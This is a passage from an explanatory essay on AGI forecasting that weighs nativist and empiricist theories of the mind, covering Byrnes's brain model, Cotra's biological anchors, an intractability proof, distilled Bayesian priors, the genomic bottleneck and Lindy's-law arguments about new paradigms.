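| Language model | Pretraining | Learning from a prompt |

If pretraining corresponds to evolution, its need for so much data is not surprising, and the fair comparison with people is how fast a trained model learns something new. But pretraining is more like an education in that it puts facts about history or programming directly into a model's weights, whereas evolution did not store such facts in the genome. Pretraining also has a head start that evolution lacked, because it uses text written by people who had already done a lot of the learning.

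Trained models can now learn some new tasks faster than people. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, and as efficiently, tested about 500 members of the public on its games without giving them instructions. It had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, but GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the median person who finished the level. Astra was run with OpenAI's setup, but a model cannot rely on memorised answers when it has to explore an unfamiliar game, so the result is strong evidence against the general claim that neural networks need more experience than people for every new task.

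Patel's examples and Astra's result are compatible because they involve different kinds of learning. When a model works out a game from its prompt, it keeps what it has learned in its context (the text and stored reasoning available to it at that moment), and its weights don't change. To give it a lasting skill, companies usually train the weights, which takes many more examples. People can learn a game in an afternoon and still know how to play it years later. A method that reliably turned what a model learns in context into lasting changes to its weights could therefore close much of the gap in learning new skills at work, even if pretraining still required trillions of words.

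## How a theory of the brain becomes a date for AGI

Several writers have derived AGI forecasts from theories of the brain in explicit steps, so readers can check how much of each forecast comes from the theory. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell (2015) compared two theories of the mind and concluded from one of them that AGI "could be surprisingly close".

### Many programs or one learner

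The first theory is evolved modularity, which the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made popular. They describe the mind as a "crowded zoo" of specialised programs, each of which evolved to solve a problem our ancestors faced, such as recognising faces, finding food or choosing a mate. Cannell preferred the second theory, universal learning. On this view, the genome supplies a learning algorithm, a system of rewards, a rough layout for the brain and a few simple circuits, and people learn everything else.

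Cannell's main evidence was that parts of the brain can take on new functions. Like Bates and colleagues, he relied on rewiring experiments. In a 2000 experiment, the hearing region of ferrets' brains received signals from the eyes and developed feature detectors like those in the visual cortex. The ferrets could see with it, though less well than with a normal visual cortex. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which they process largely in regions that sighted people use for vision.

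If evolved modularity is right, engineers may have to design a long list of mechanisms one by one. If universal learning is right, they need one good learning algorithm, suitable data and enough hardware. Cannell thought deep learning was already providing the algorithm, and estimated that a single graphics chip could train a network with about 10 billion connections. The human brain has about 100 trillion:

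100 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 10,000

A large organisation could afford 10,000 chips, so Cannell expected AGI might arrive around the time engineers could train brain-sized networks. OpenAI had a cluster of 10,000 much faster chips by 2020, but AGI did not immediately follow. The forecast therefore also depended on how good the algorithms and data would be, which the ferret experiments could not show.

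Readers objected to the theory itself, pointing out that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, that damage to one region can leave a person permanently unable to recognise faces, and that a foal can walk within hours of birth. Cannell replied that a region specialises according to what it connects to, so whichever region receives signals from the eyes becomes visual. On his account, damage destroys whatever the region had learned, and newborn animals rely on innate circuits in the brainstem, which the theory allows.

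Another reader pointed out that these experiments mostly replace one sense with another. A region could switch from one sense to another and still have built-in machinery for processing sensory signals. The reader asked whether a region had ever switched to a very different job, for instance from controlling movement to sensing, and Cannell couldn't name a case.

In a 2019 interview, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said he would expect AGI to take longer if he learned that evolution had built a lot into people. A commenter offered him evidence for "massive modularity", the view that specialised modules do a huge share of human thinking. The evidence included universal grammar and a reasoning puzzle in which people work out which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. People do much better when the rule is about a social exchange, such as who may have a benefit, than when it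 is about letters and numbers.

Shah was not persuaded. He suggested that babies learn a great deal about objects and causes by pushing things over, and that they may pick up a general sense of hierarchy this way and later apply it to grammar. He accepted that reflexes are innate and that emotions mostly are too. But an AI doesn't need a breathing reflex if people supply its electricity, and he doubted that innate reflexes and emotions explain why people are good at chess or plumbing.

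The card puzzle is also weak evidence of innateness, because adults have had years of practice with social rules. The exchange shows how imprecise the inference can be even when someone states it openly. Shah said which way the evidence would move his estimate, but neither he nor the commenter said how many years a social-exchange module would add.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, who also expects AGI to need a better learning algorithm than today's, has a more detailed theory. In the January 2026 revision of *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain*, he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that, like a neural network with random weights, it produces nothing useful until it has learned something. This part consists of the cortex and striatum (about 80% of the brain) and the cerebellum (about 10%).

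The rest of the brain, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth. Byrnes calls it the Steering Subsystem because it supplies drives and sends the learning regions signals about what is good or bad. It can also control behaviour directly. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects straight to one that makes the mouse run.

This theory has both nativist and empiricist elements. Suppose a bird is born able to judge whether a song is good but unable to sing one. It could learn to sing by trial and error, guided by that innate judgement, and a learning algorithm would then have produced an innate behaviour. Adam Marblestone proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training goals into the brain, and he later adopted Byrnes's division in *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk.

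Byrnes gives several kinds of evidence:

- Some researchers think that the brainstem and nearby regions control most of what newborns do, and that the cortex takes over gradually during the first year.
- The cortex has a similar structure throughout but handles vision, language and planning. A single learning algorithm could explain this, since transformers can also learn to produce text, images or movements.
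- The cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny cells that mix incoming signals, and Byrnes thinks the fine details of their wiring are random. If so, the regions that receive their output can't know in advance what it means and have to learn.

The third argument is the most distinctive. It has some support from fruit flies, because genetically identical flies have different wiring in a comparable structure. Byrnes infers the randomness in the human cerebellum and doesn't cite a direct measurement of it. He says his confidence comes mostly from years of finding that the theory explains other facts about the brain, which is hard for anyone else to check. Pinker, Cosmides, Tooby and Tenenbaum would probably disagree with him about the cortex.

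To get from this theory to a date, Byrnes divides the work into three parts. Engineers would have to figure out how the learning regions learn, understand enough of the Steering Subsystem, and then build and train the system.

Byrnes argues that the first part is easier than the brain's complexity suggests, because a learning algorithm is much simpler than what it learns. The rule that adjusts a neural network's weights takes a few lines of code, even though the trained weights are bewildering. Humans invented quantum mechanics, which had no counterpart in our ancestors' lives, so he thinks the brain's learning algorithm must rely on very general principles, such as that things are often made of other things. The cortex has about 180 distinguishable areas, but engineers could copy the layout from neuroscientists. They might also leave out some parts of the brain, since people can live independently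 and hold down a job without a cerebellum.

Byrnes's next post, *Two Subsystems*, argues that AGI would need only a small part of the Steering Subsystem. A machine would probably need curiosity, and perhaps a drive to pay attention to human language, at least early in training. It would not need hunger, or social instincts such as sympathy and guilt, since people who lack normal social feelings can still be very intelligent. (Byrnes thinks a machine without those instincts would be dangerous, but that doesn't affect when someone could build it.) Building and training the system might add a couple of years.

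Byrnes's overall estimate is 5 to 25 years, though he adds that it could be more or less. His theory shortens the list of things to discover but doesn't determine how long each discovery will take. He says he doesn't know whether understanding the learning regions will take less than 5 years or as long as 100. The estimate also applies only to brain-like AGI. According to a summary of the revised series, *New Version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he does not regard today's language models as AGI, so progress in them wouldn't necessarily bring his date closer.

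### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra's *Draft Report on AI Timelines* (2020) gave a quantitative forecast for "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

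Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, and then estimated when someone could afford it. She measured computation in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Nobody knew how much computation would be enough, so she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the training. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, then growing up takes

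10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Byrnes discusses this figure in *Brain-Inspired AGI and the "Lifetime Anchor"* (2021). Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a summary of the report, gives two reasons why Cotra's final figure is 10,000 times higher, at 10²⁸. Human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and a lower figure would have implied a substantial chance that existing AI systems were already big enough to be transformative.

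The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm, roughly 10⁴ FLOP a second. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds this gives

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The other anchors start from how much the brain computes in a second and estimate how much data a machine would need:

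computation = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

A "lesson" is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made a learner better or worse. It might last a second for predicting a word and years for running a company. The number of lessons depends on how many adjustable numbers the machine has. For the neural network anchors, Cotra assumed the machine has as many adjustable numbers as a typical network with the brain's computing power would have. For the genome anchor, she assumed it has only as many as there are bytes in the human genome, but that each lesson lasts years, because a gene's effect takes a long time to show in evolution.

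The lifetime anchor is closest to empiricism, because it assumes that a good general learner needs only a lifetime of experience. The evolution anchor fits the view that evolution produced most of human intelligence and that engineers would have to repeat the process. The genome anchor also makes more sense if most of what matters for intelligence is in the genome, since an adult brain contains much that the genome does not specify.

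### From an anchor to a year

If the computation available for training grows by the same factor each year, the time until it reaches an anchor is

years = log(anchor ÷ current training computation) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

AI companies rarely publish how much computation they use. Outside estimates for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, are about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so 10²⁷ is a reasonable round figure for the largest training runs of late 2026. But Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, and algorithms have improved. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, cites estimates that they have become about 3 times as efficient each year, while the computation in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6 times a year. Over six years, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency multiplies up to about 730, so 10²⁷ FLOP now does the work of about 7 × 10²⁹ in 2020. Together, the two trends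 make a growth factor of about 10.7 a year. For the genome anchor, which is 10³³, this gives

log(10³³ ÷ (7 × 10²⁹)) ÷ log(10.7) ≈ 3.15 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 3.1 years

The table does the same for each anchor and adds a column for growth of 3.6 times a year, the combined rate implied by Cotra's 2020 assumptions about hardware, spending and algorithms.

| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Median FLOP | Years from now at 10.7 times a year | Years from now at 3.6 times a year |
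|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | already passed | already passed |
| Neural network, short lessons | 15% | 10³² | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Neural network, medium lessons | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Neural network, long lessons | 20% | 10³⁷ | 7.0 | 12.9 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 10.8 | 20.1 |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were far too low.

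The longer times in the table are optimistic, because growth this fast can't continue for long. Reaching the evolution anchor in 10.8 years would take training runs about a million times larger than today's, even after allowing for better algorithms. Cotra assumed that a company would never spend more than 1% of the largest economy's yearly output on a training run. If spending stopped growing, further growth would have to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms. If chip prices halved every 2.5 years and algorithms doubled in efficiency every 3 years, which is close to what she assumed, growth would be only 1.66 times a year.

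The growth rate determines how much a theory of the mind can change the date. Suppose a forecaster gives the lifetime anchor 80% and the evolution anchor 20%, and averages the powers of ten:

0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 41 = 30.6

If the forecaster becomes a nativist and swaps the weights, the average rises to 38.4. The machine now needs 10^7.8, or about 60 million, times as much computation. That delays AGI by about 8 years at 10.7 times a year, 14 years at 3.6 times and 35 years at 1.66 times. Moving all the weight from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor delays it by 13, 23 or 59 years. (Cotra combined whole probability distributions instead of averaging single figures, but moving weight has the same kind of effect.)

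### Do the anchors measure anything relevant?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, argued in 2021 that the whole method was mistaken, partly because training a network is nothing like repeating evolution. Evolution makes random changes to genes and keeps those that help animals reproduce. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error. It might need only a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution used, so the total for evolution is a poor estimate of what AGI requires.

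Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He had already argued, in *“Biological Anchors” Is About Bounding, Not Pinpointing, AI Timelines* (2021), that people should use the anchors to set limits on the date. Evolution produced human intelligence without a plan, so a company with as much computation as evolution used could presumably produce it too, which would make the evolution anchor an upper limit.

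However, Cotra's evolutionary anchor could be too low to serve as an upper limit. Sempere (2022), in *A Concern About the “Evolutionary Anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s Report*, points out that Cotra counted only the computation done by neurons. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment, including weather, food and predators, which could take many orders of magnitude more computation. Evolution may also have been lucky to produce intelligence on Earth. Only planets where it did so have anyone to make such an estimate, so its success here doesn't show that the same amount of computation would usually be enough.

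The lifetime anchor's raw figure of 10²⁴ FLOP comes from the brain, but most of the final 10²⁸ depends on an estimate of how much worse machines are than brains at learning. According to Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026), reader David Schneider-Joseph noticed that Cotra had based this estimate partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given about the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provide almost no evidence of how good learning algorithms were in 2020.

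Alexander defends the forecast by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a network with the brain's computing power and training tasks that last hours or days, hardly changes the date. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that this is no reason to trust the remaining anchor. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, which had no bearing on how people evolved, and a method that produces one meaningless estimate may well produce others.

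The anchors that most resemble empiricism and nativism had little effect on Cotra's date, if Alexander is right that they cancel out. She gave them a combined weight of only 15%, and one made the date earlier while the other made it later. She put most of the weight on the neural network anchors, which require a guess at the brain's computing power but no view on how much of the mind is innate.

### How the 2020 forecast has fared

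Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and she gave it about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. By February 2026, according to Alexander, most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible.

He thinks Cotra's main error was underestimating how fast algorithms improve. She expected a gain of about 30% a year, while the later estimates are about 200%. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition, which found that a 2019 network needed 44 times less computation than a 2012 network to reach the same accuracy. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not work on that goal directly. But image recognition was by then a fairly easy task with less room for improvement, and algorithms for the hardest tasks have improved faster. Cotra wrote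 that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. When the analyst John Crox put newer growth figures into a 2023 successor to her model, the date for AGI moved to 2030. The error probably involved more than one number, though. A reader's comment on Alexander's article, *“Mis-estimating One Parameter Can Ruin the Whole Project”*, points out that Cotra's 2022 update made about five changes, and none of them was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress.

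Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, and events have supported the earlier date. It is less clear whether he was right about the reason, which was that researchers would find new methods before the current ones succeeded. Alexander thinks the current methods improved faster than Cotra expected, but *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* counts the shift to models that reason at length before answering as the kind of change Yudkowsky expected.

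The evidence so far also counts against the lifetime anchor. By the calculation above, training runs have passed its median by a factor of about 70, but AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A defender could say that measured efficiency gains overstate how much machines have improved at learning in general. Either way, the largest known error in the forecast was about the pace of engineering, and avoiding it required no knowledge of infants or brains.

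### A proof that learning is intractable

All these forecasts assume that enough computation and data would eventually produce AGI. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues published a proof, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the computation it requires grows so fast with the problem's size that no realistic computer could solve large cases. If each extra detail doubled the work, a problem with 100 details would take about 10³⁰ steps.

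The proof imagines an engineer under very favourable conditions:

1. The engineer can collect examples of situations and what people do in them, without errors or gaps.
2. The goal is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves as a person might in new situations. It only has to do slightly better than chance.
3. Suppose a fast method could always find such a program when one exists. The same method could then solve another problem, which is to tell whether some short program fits a set of data perfectly or no short program does much better than guessing.
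4. Computer scientists already knew that this second problem is at least as hard as a huge family of problems, called NP, for which nobody has found a fast general method. Nearly all of them believe that none exists.

So if that belief is right, the engineer's fast method can't exist either. Van Rooij and her colleagues concluded that AI built in the near future can't come close to human cognition, however much data companies collect.

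The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied later that year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable*, that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no fast method works for every possible pattern of situations and behaviour, but an engineer only needs a method that works for the human pattern, which might be among the easier cases. Finding the shortest route through many cities is also intractable in general, yet software has found the shortest route through tens of thousands of real locations.

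Guerzhoy argues that anyone repairing the proof would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, and would also have to account for the inductive biases of the particular learning system.

Guerzhoy's reply shows that the proof fails as an argument about AGI. The same reasoning would apply to recognising handwritten digits if one allowed any pattern of images and labels, yet neural networks have recognised digits well since 1989. As with Gold's 1967 proof about grammar, a nativist could read the theorem as evidence that people start with helpful biases. But a machine can have helpful biases too, and the theorem doesn't show which biases a transformer has or whether they suit human behaviour.

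## Why nativist premises need not mean long timelines

Even if nativists are right that children are born with helpful biases for grammar, objects, number and other minds, AGI could still arrive soon. Machines might do without these biases or acquire them through training, or engineers might quickly work out how to build them in. A nativist who expects AGI to be far off has to argue against all three possibilities.

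### Using more data instead

Nativism can be true of children without being true of computers. According to Long, people who say that AI needs innate structure usually borrow the poverty of the stimulus argument, which is about children. The argument may not apply to machines, which often have far more data than people.

Suppose an innate bias saves a learner a billion sentences of practice. A child would need that bias, but a model might learn without it, because a billion sentences of ten words each is only 10 billion words, less than a thousandth of the 15 trillion that a company can use to train a model.

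The best nativist reply is that the amount of data a learner needs might grow exponentially with the number of things it has to keep track of. If each extra thing doubles the number of examples needed, a model with 200,000 times as much data as a child can keep track of only about 18 more things. English grammar can't be that demanding, because large models have learned it. Other abilities might be, and for some the data hardly exists. Nobody has recorded trillions of examples of people handling unfamiliar tools or noticing that a colleague is upset.

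Long also appeals to evolution, which began with no knowledge of grammar or objects and eventually produced people. If evolution could do that, domain-specific starting structure can't be strictly necessary for human-level intelligence. But Dileep George, then at the AI company Vicarious, pointed out in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2017) that evolution worked with proteins and cells, which already obeyed the physics of the world that animals had to survive in. Assumptions about that world were therefore built in, and George thought it might be infeasible to evolve intelligence without them.

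This is a strong objection to rerunning evolution on a computer. It is weaker against training on video and human writing, which come from the same physical world and contain many of its regularities. George also didn't conclude that AGI was far off. He recommended looking to the brain for biases specific enough to make learning fast but general enough to keep it versatile.

### Giving a network a bias through practice

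Lake and Baroni's network learned to recombine words by practising on many small languages. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) went further. They chose a bias in advance and tried to transfer it to a network.

The idea for the bias came from a program by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi that learns formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The program is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior, a probability for each possible rule before it receives any examples. Its prior gives higher probabilities to rules with short definitions. The program can often find the right rule from ten examples or fewer, but its search is far too slow for a language like English.

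McCoy and Griffiths transferred a similar prior as follows:

1. They wrote a program that builds languages out of simple operations, such as joining two strings, choosing between them, or nesting one inside another (AB, AABB, AAABBB). Languages that need few operations come up most often.
2. They used it to generate 25,000 languages.
3. For each language, they copied the network and briefly trained the copy on some of the strings.
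4. They tested the copy on other strings from the same language.
5. They adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would have learned that language better.

Ordinary training looks for weights *w* that make a network's error small. This kind of meta-learning looks for starting weights that make the error small after training:

average over languages of error(train(w, language))

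Suppose a learner has a single weight. Each task has its own best value for the weight, somewhere between 8 and 12, and a short round of training moves the weight halfway to that value. If the best value is 12, a learner that starts at 0 reaches only 6, while one that starts at 10 reaches 11. Meta-learning would move the starting weight towards 10.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 new languages. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program to do equally well, but the network with the distilled bias nearly matched the program. It also took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the program took between a minute and a week.

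They then trained both networks on up to 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children. The table gives each network's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Network and training text | Ordinary start | Distilled bias |
|---|---|---|
| Large network, all the text | 19.75 | 19.67 |
| Large network, half the text | 23.4 | 22.7 |
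| Small network, 1/32 of the text | 57.4 | 51.2 |

The bias made almost no difference when there was plenty of text, but it could help noticeably when text was scarce. It also helped with sentences that repeat a structure, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", as one would expect from a bias towards repetition and nesting. When such sentences were excluded from one set of grammar tests, the two networks scored almost the same (73.3% and 73.2%). In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) used the same method to give networks biases that help them learn new concepts quickly.

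### What the practice put there

The strongest objection is that the network never acquired the prior. Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* that the method only gives the network a good starting point. In the example with one weight, starting at 10 helps if training is short. After many rounds, the weight settles at whatever value best fits the few examples, just as it would have from 0. A real prior has the same influence however long the learner trains on those examples.

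McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network's error on its training strings kept falling, but its error on new strings rose, most clearly in languages with a wide variety of strings.

They also objected to the scoring, which considered only the 25 most common strings in each language. In one language, every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 examples with at most 16 As, the network got a perfect score. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As, and on longer strings it always stopped too early. With 100,000 examples, the limit rose to 45. A learner that had found the rule could continue indefinitely. Still, 38 As is more than twice as many as in the longest of the 1,000 examples, so the network had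 generalized somewhat beyond its training.

*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) suggests that the network had learned to count. Practising mostly on simple languages worked no better than practising mostly on complex ones, which is hard to explain if the network absorbs a preference for simplicity. Practice on just one language could help as much as practice on 5,000 if that language required something like counting, but practice on languages with simpler rules did little. A similar type of network that can't keep exact counts gained nothing from the practice. Goodale and colleagues did not look inside the networks for a counter, so their evidence is indirect.

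These results suggest that training can give a network useful structure, but not necessarily the structure its designers intended. Someone has to know which exercises will produce the right mechanism, and the network's architecture has to be able to implement it. A nativist can reasonably say that counting is an easy case, because it is much harder to write a program that generates 25,000 exercises in working out what other people want.

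Ordinary pretraining can also change a network's biases without anyone choosing the exercises. Griffiths and colleagues argue that a pretrained network's biases can be entirely different from those of the same design trained from scratch. Marcus objects to stretching the word "learning" to cover whatever evolution made innate. He might reasonably call a network with a distilled bias a nativist system, since it has the bias before it reads any English. But the label doesn't matter for a forecast if a computer can install the bias in a few days or months.

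### How much the genome could specify

Whatever the genome contributes to the mind has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four kinds, so recording it takes 2 bits:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

That is about a fiftieth of the text used to train GPT-2.

A full list of the brain's connections would be much longer. To record a connection, you have to name the neuron at the other end, and with about 100 billion neurons, each name takes 37 bits. For 100 trillion connections, that comes to

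100 trillion × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

or about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in *Critique of Pure Learning*, rounds this to a factor of a million and calls the limit the "genomic bottleneck". The worm *C. elegans* has no such problem. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which would take only about 63,000 bits to list, and its genome holds about 100 million.

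Bates and colleagues, and later Patel, took the mismatch as evidence that little human knowledge is innate. Zador thinks much animal behaviour is innate. Two related species of mice, for example, dig different kinds of burrow, and pups raised by the other species still dig their own species' kind. He thinks the genome contains rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections.

Zador and Alexei Koulakov tested whether a short set of rules could produce a network that works before it has learned anything:

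1. They train a large network on a task, such as recognising handwritten digits.
2. A much smaller network, which plays the part of the genome, learns to predict the large network's weights. It receives the labels of two units and gives the weight between them.
3. They use the small network to generate the weights of a new large one.
4. The new network trains further, and the cycle repeats.

The small network generates the weights of the large one. It has too few weights to memorise them all, so it has to find patterns in them. The method compressed networks for recognising digits and small photographs by a factor of 100 to 1,000 while keeping much of their ability. In the Atari game Beam Rider, a small network with 9,994 weights generated one with about 3.3 million. The generated networks played well from the first few games, even when compressed 3,600-fold.

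These tasks are much simpler than anything that would count as AGI, but the experiment shows that a short description can produce a network with useful abilities from the start. It also shows that researchers can find such a description by letting a network learn the task and then compressing the result.

A nativist can reply that a short description may still be very hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key is only 16 bytes long, but a computer trying a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. The genome also needs a living cell to read it, and the cell's chemistry carries out much of the process of building a brain. Engineers would have to replace whatever the cell contributes, so the full description may be much longer than 775 megabytes.

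The comparison with a key is too pessimistic because a partly correct structure can help a lot, whereas a nearly correct key is useless. Convolution improved image recognition without anyone understanding the rest of the visual system. Researchers can therefore work towards the right structure gradually, as evolution did, rather than having to guess it all at once. The genome anchor in Cotra's forecast was an attempt to estimate how much computation such a search would need.

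Zador has a different reason to think the search will be hard. He argues that perceiving and acting, which all animals do, are the difficult part of intelligence, and that planning and reasoning are comparatively easy. He therefore proposes mouse-level AI as the first goal. In his view, people aren't much better at learning than other apes, and succeeded mainly because they pass on knowledge through culture. If he is right, work on language models started with the abilities that evolved last. The difficulty of perceiving and acting could delay capable robots for a long time, but it would matter less for AGI defined as a machine that can do most cognitive work.

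### Tuning a model to its subject

Engineers don't always need to know what structure they are looking for. Each unit in a neural network normally applies a fixed curve to the sum of its inputs. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let training choose the shape of the curve. They trained transformers on one kind of data, such as Python code, and adjusted two curves along with the weights. They then trained new models from scratch, keeping only the curves, a total of 128 numbers.

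The curves improved results on all seven datasets, which covered English, computer code and school mathematics. Curves tuned on English usually worked well for code too, but those tuned on mathematics made models worse at English. Curves tuned on text in scrambled order worked very badly, so the useful ones must have captured something about the structure of the data.

This is good evidence for the nativist claim that domain-specific biases help. But these biases were tiny and a computer found them automatically, which weakens the case for a long delay before AGI.

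None of the more than 6,000 models in the study had more than 120 million weights, and nobody knows whether the benefit would persist in a large model. A general system would also need different biases for different subjects. In mathematics, tuned curves raised accuracy by 3.5% to 7.5% in models that specialised in one type of question, but by only 1.3% in a model that handled all types. Teney and colleagues leave open how to combine several specialised biases in one general model. This gap is probably the best nativist answer to their result, because different kinds of core knowledge also have to work together. For example, a child needs to understand both people and objects to predict what someone will do with a box.

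### How long a new paradigm might take

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that even if AGI needs something more radical than a better scaling curve, this wouldn't justify ignoring the risk of early AGI. He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the next advance of that size should take about nine more years. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, which suggests 16 years for an advance as big as that.

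Alexander then estimates a 25% chance of an advance like the transformer within three years, and of one like deep learning within five. These figures follow from a common form of the law. If the last such advance was *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *t* years is

a / (a + t)

This equals 75% when *t* is a third of *a*, which is 3 years for the transformer and 5.3 years for deep learning. The table also covers longer waits and the multi-layer network, which Alexander dates to 1967.

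| Advance as big as | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander's arithmetic is right, but the same rule gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance is more than 27 years away. His argument works against people who are confident that AGI is far off, but it gives no reason to be confident that AGI is near. The result also depends heavily on how big the missing advance is. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Someone who thinks the whole approach is wrong would start from the bottom row of the table.

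The strongest nativist objection is that the next big advance may not be the one AGI needs, and AGI may need several. Suppose it needs two advances as big as the transformer, and researchers look for both at once. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding both within nine years is 25%, rather than the 50% chance of finding one. If AGI needs ten such advances, the chance of finding them all within 27 years is only about 6%. The number of innate systems therefore matters here, although a module for recognising faces would be a much smaller advance than the transformer, and one discovery might provide several modules.

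Alexander considers two other objections. One is that researchers have already made the easy discoveries. He answers that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. His own list of landmarks doesn't fit this very well. It has a gap of 43 years after 1967 and then gaps of seven, five and two years, though the most recent landmarks may look less important later. The other objection is that a new method would take years to scale up. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander says companies spent most of that time building up computing power they now have.

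He also expects companies to stick with language models until scaling stops working, then try other ideas and find one that works within a few months. This is the weakest part of his case, because it assumes that a good enough idea will already exist. If companies neglect alternatives while scaling works, some of the necessary research may not have been done.

AI could shorten the search for the missing structure by doing some of the research. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a view common among people who work on AI safety, that AI will probably automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years. How much this helps depends on which parts of the work it speeds up. If half of a nine-year project becomes ten times as fast and the other half stays the same, the project still takes about five years. The search could end much sooner if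 researchers can find the structure by trying network designs on a computer, since an AI can test thousands of them in the time it takes a psychologist to recruit a few dozen babies. Progress could remain slow if the search requires experiments on infants or brains.

### What a nativist still needs for a late date

A nativist who expects AGI to be far off needs to defend several claims that have nothing to do with whether people are born with rich mental structure:

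- For some abilities that AGI needs, no realistic amount of data can replace innate structure.
- Neither pretraining nor practice on specially designed tasks will produce a good enough substitute.
- Engineers will need a long time to find the structure, because it has many separate parts or because partial versions of it don't help much.
- AI won't greatly speed up the slowest parts of that search.

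The chance that data, training and engineering all fail to solve the problem depends on how closely their failures are connected. Suppose a forecaster gives each a 30% chance of solving it within ten years, with AI's help already included. If the three are independent, the chance that they all fail is about 34%. If they fail for the same reason, it could be as high as 70%. A nativist might expect a shared reason, since a structure that is intricate and closely tied to having a body would be hard to replace with data, hard to teach and hard to discover. But showing that babies are born with the structure would not be enough to establish that it is this complicated.

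## What named researchers have predicted

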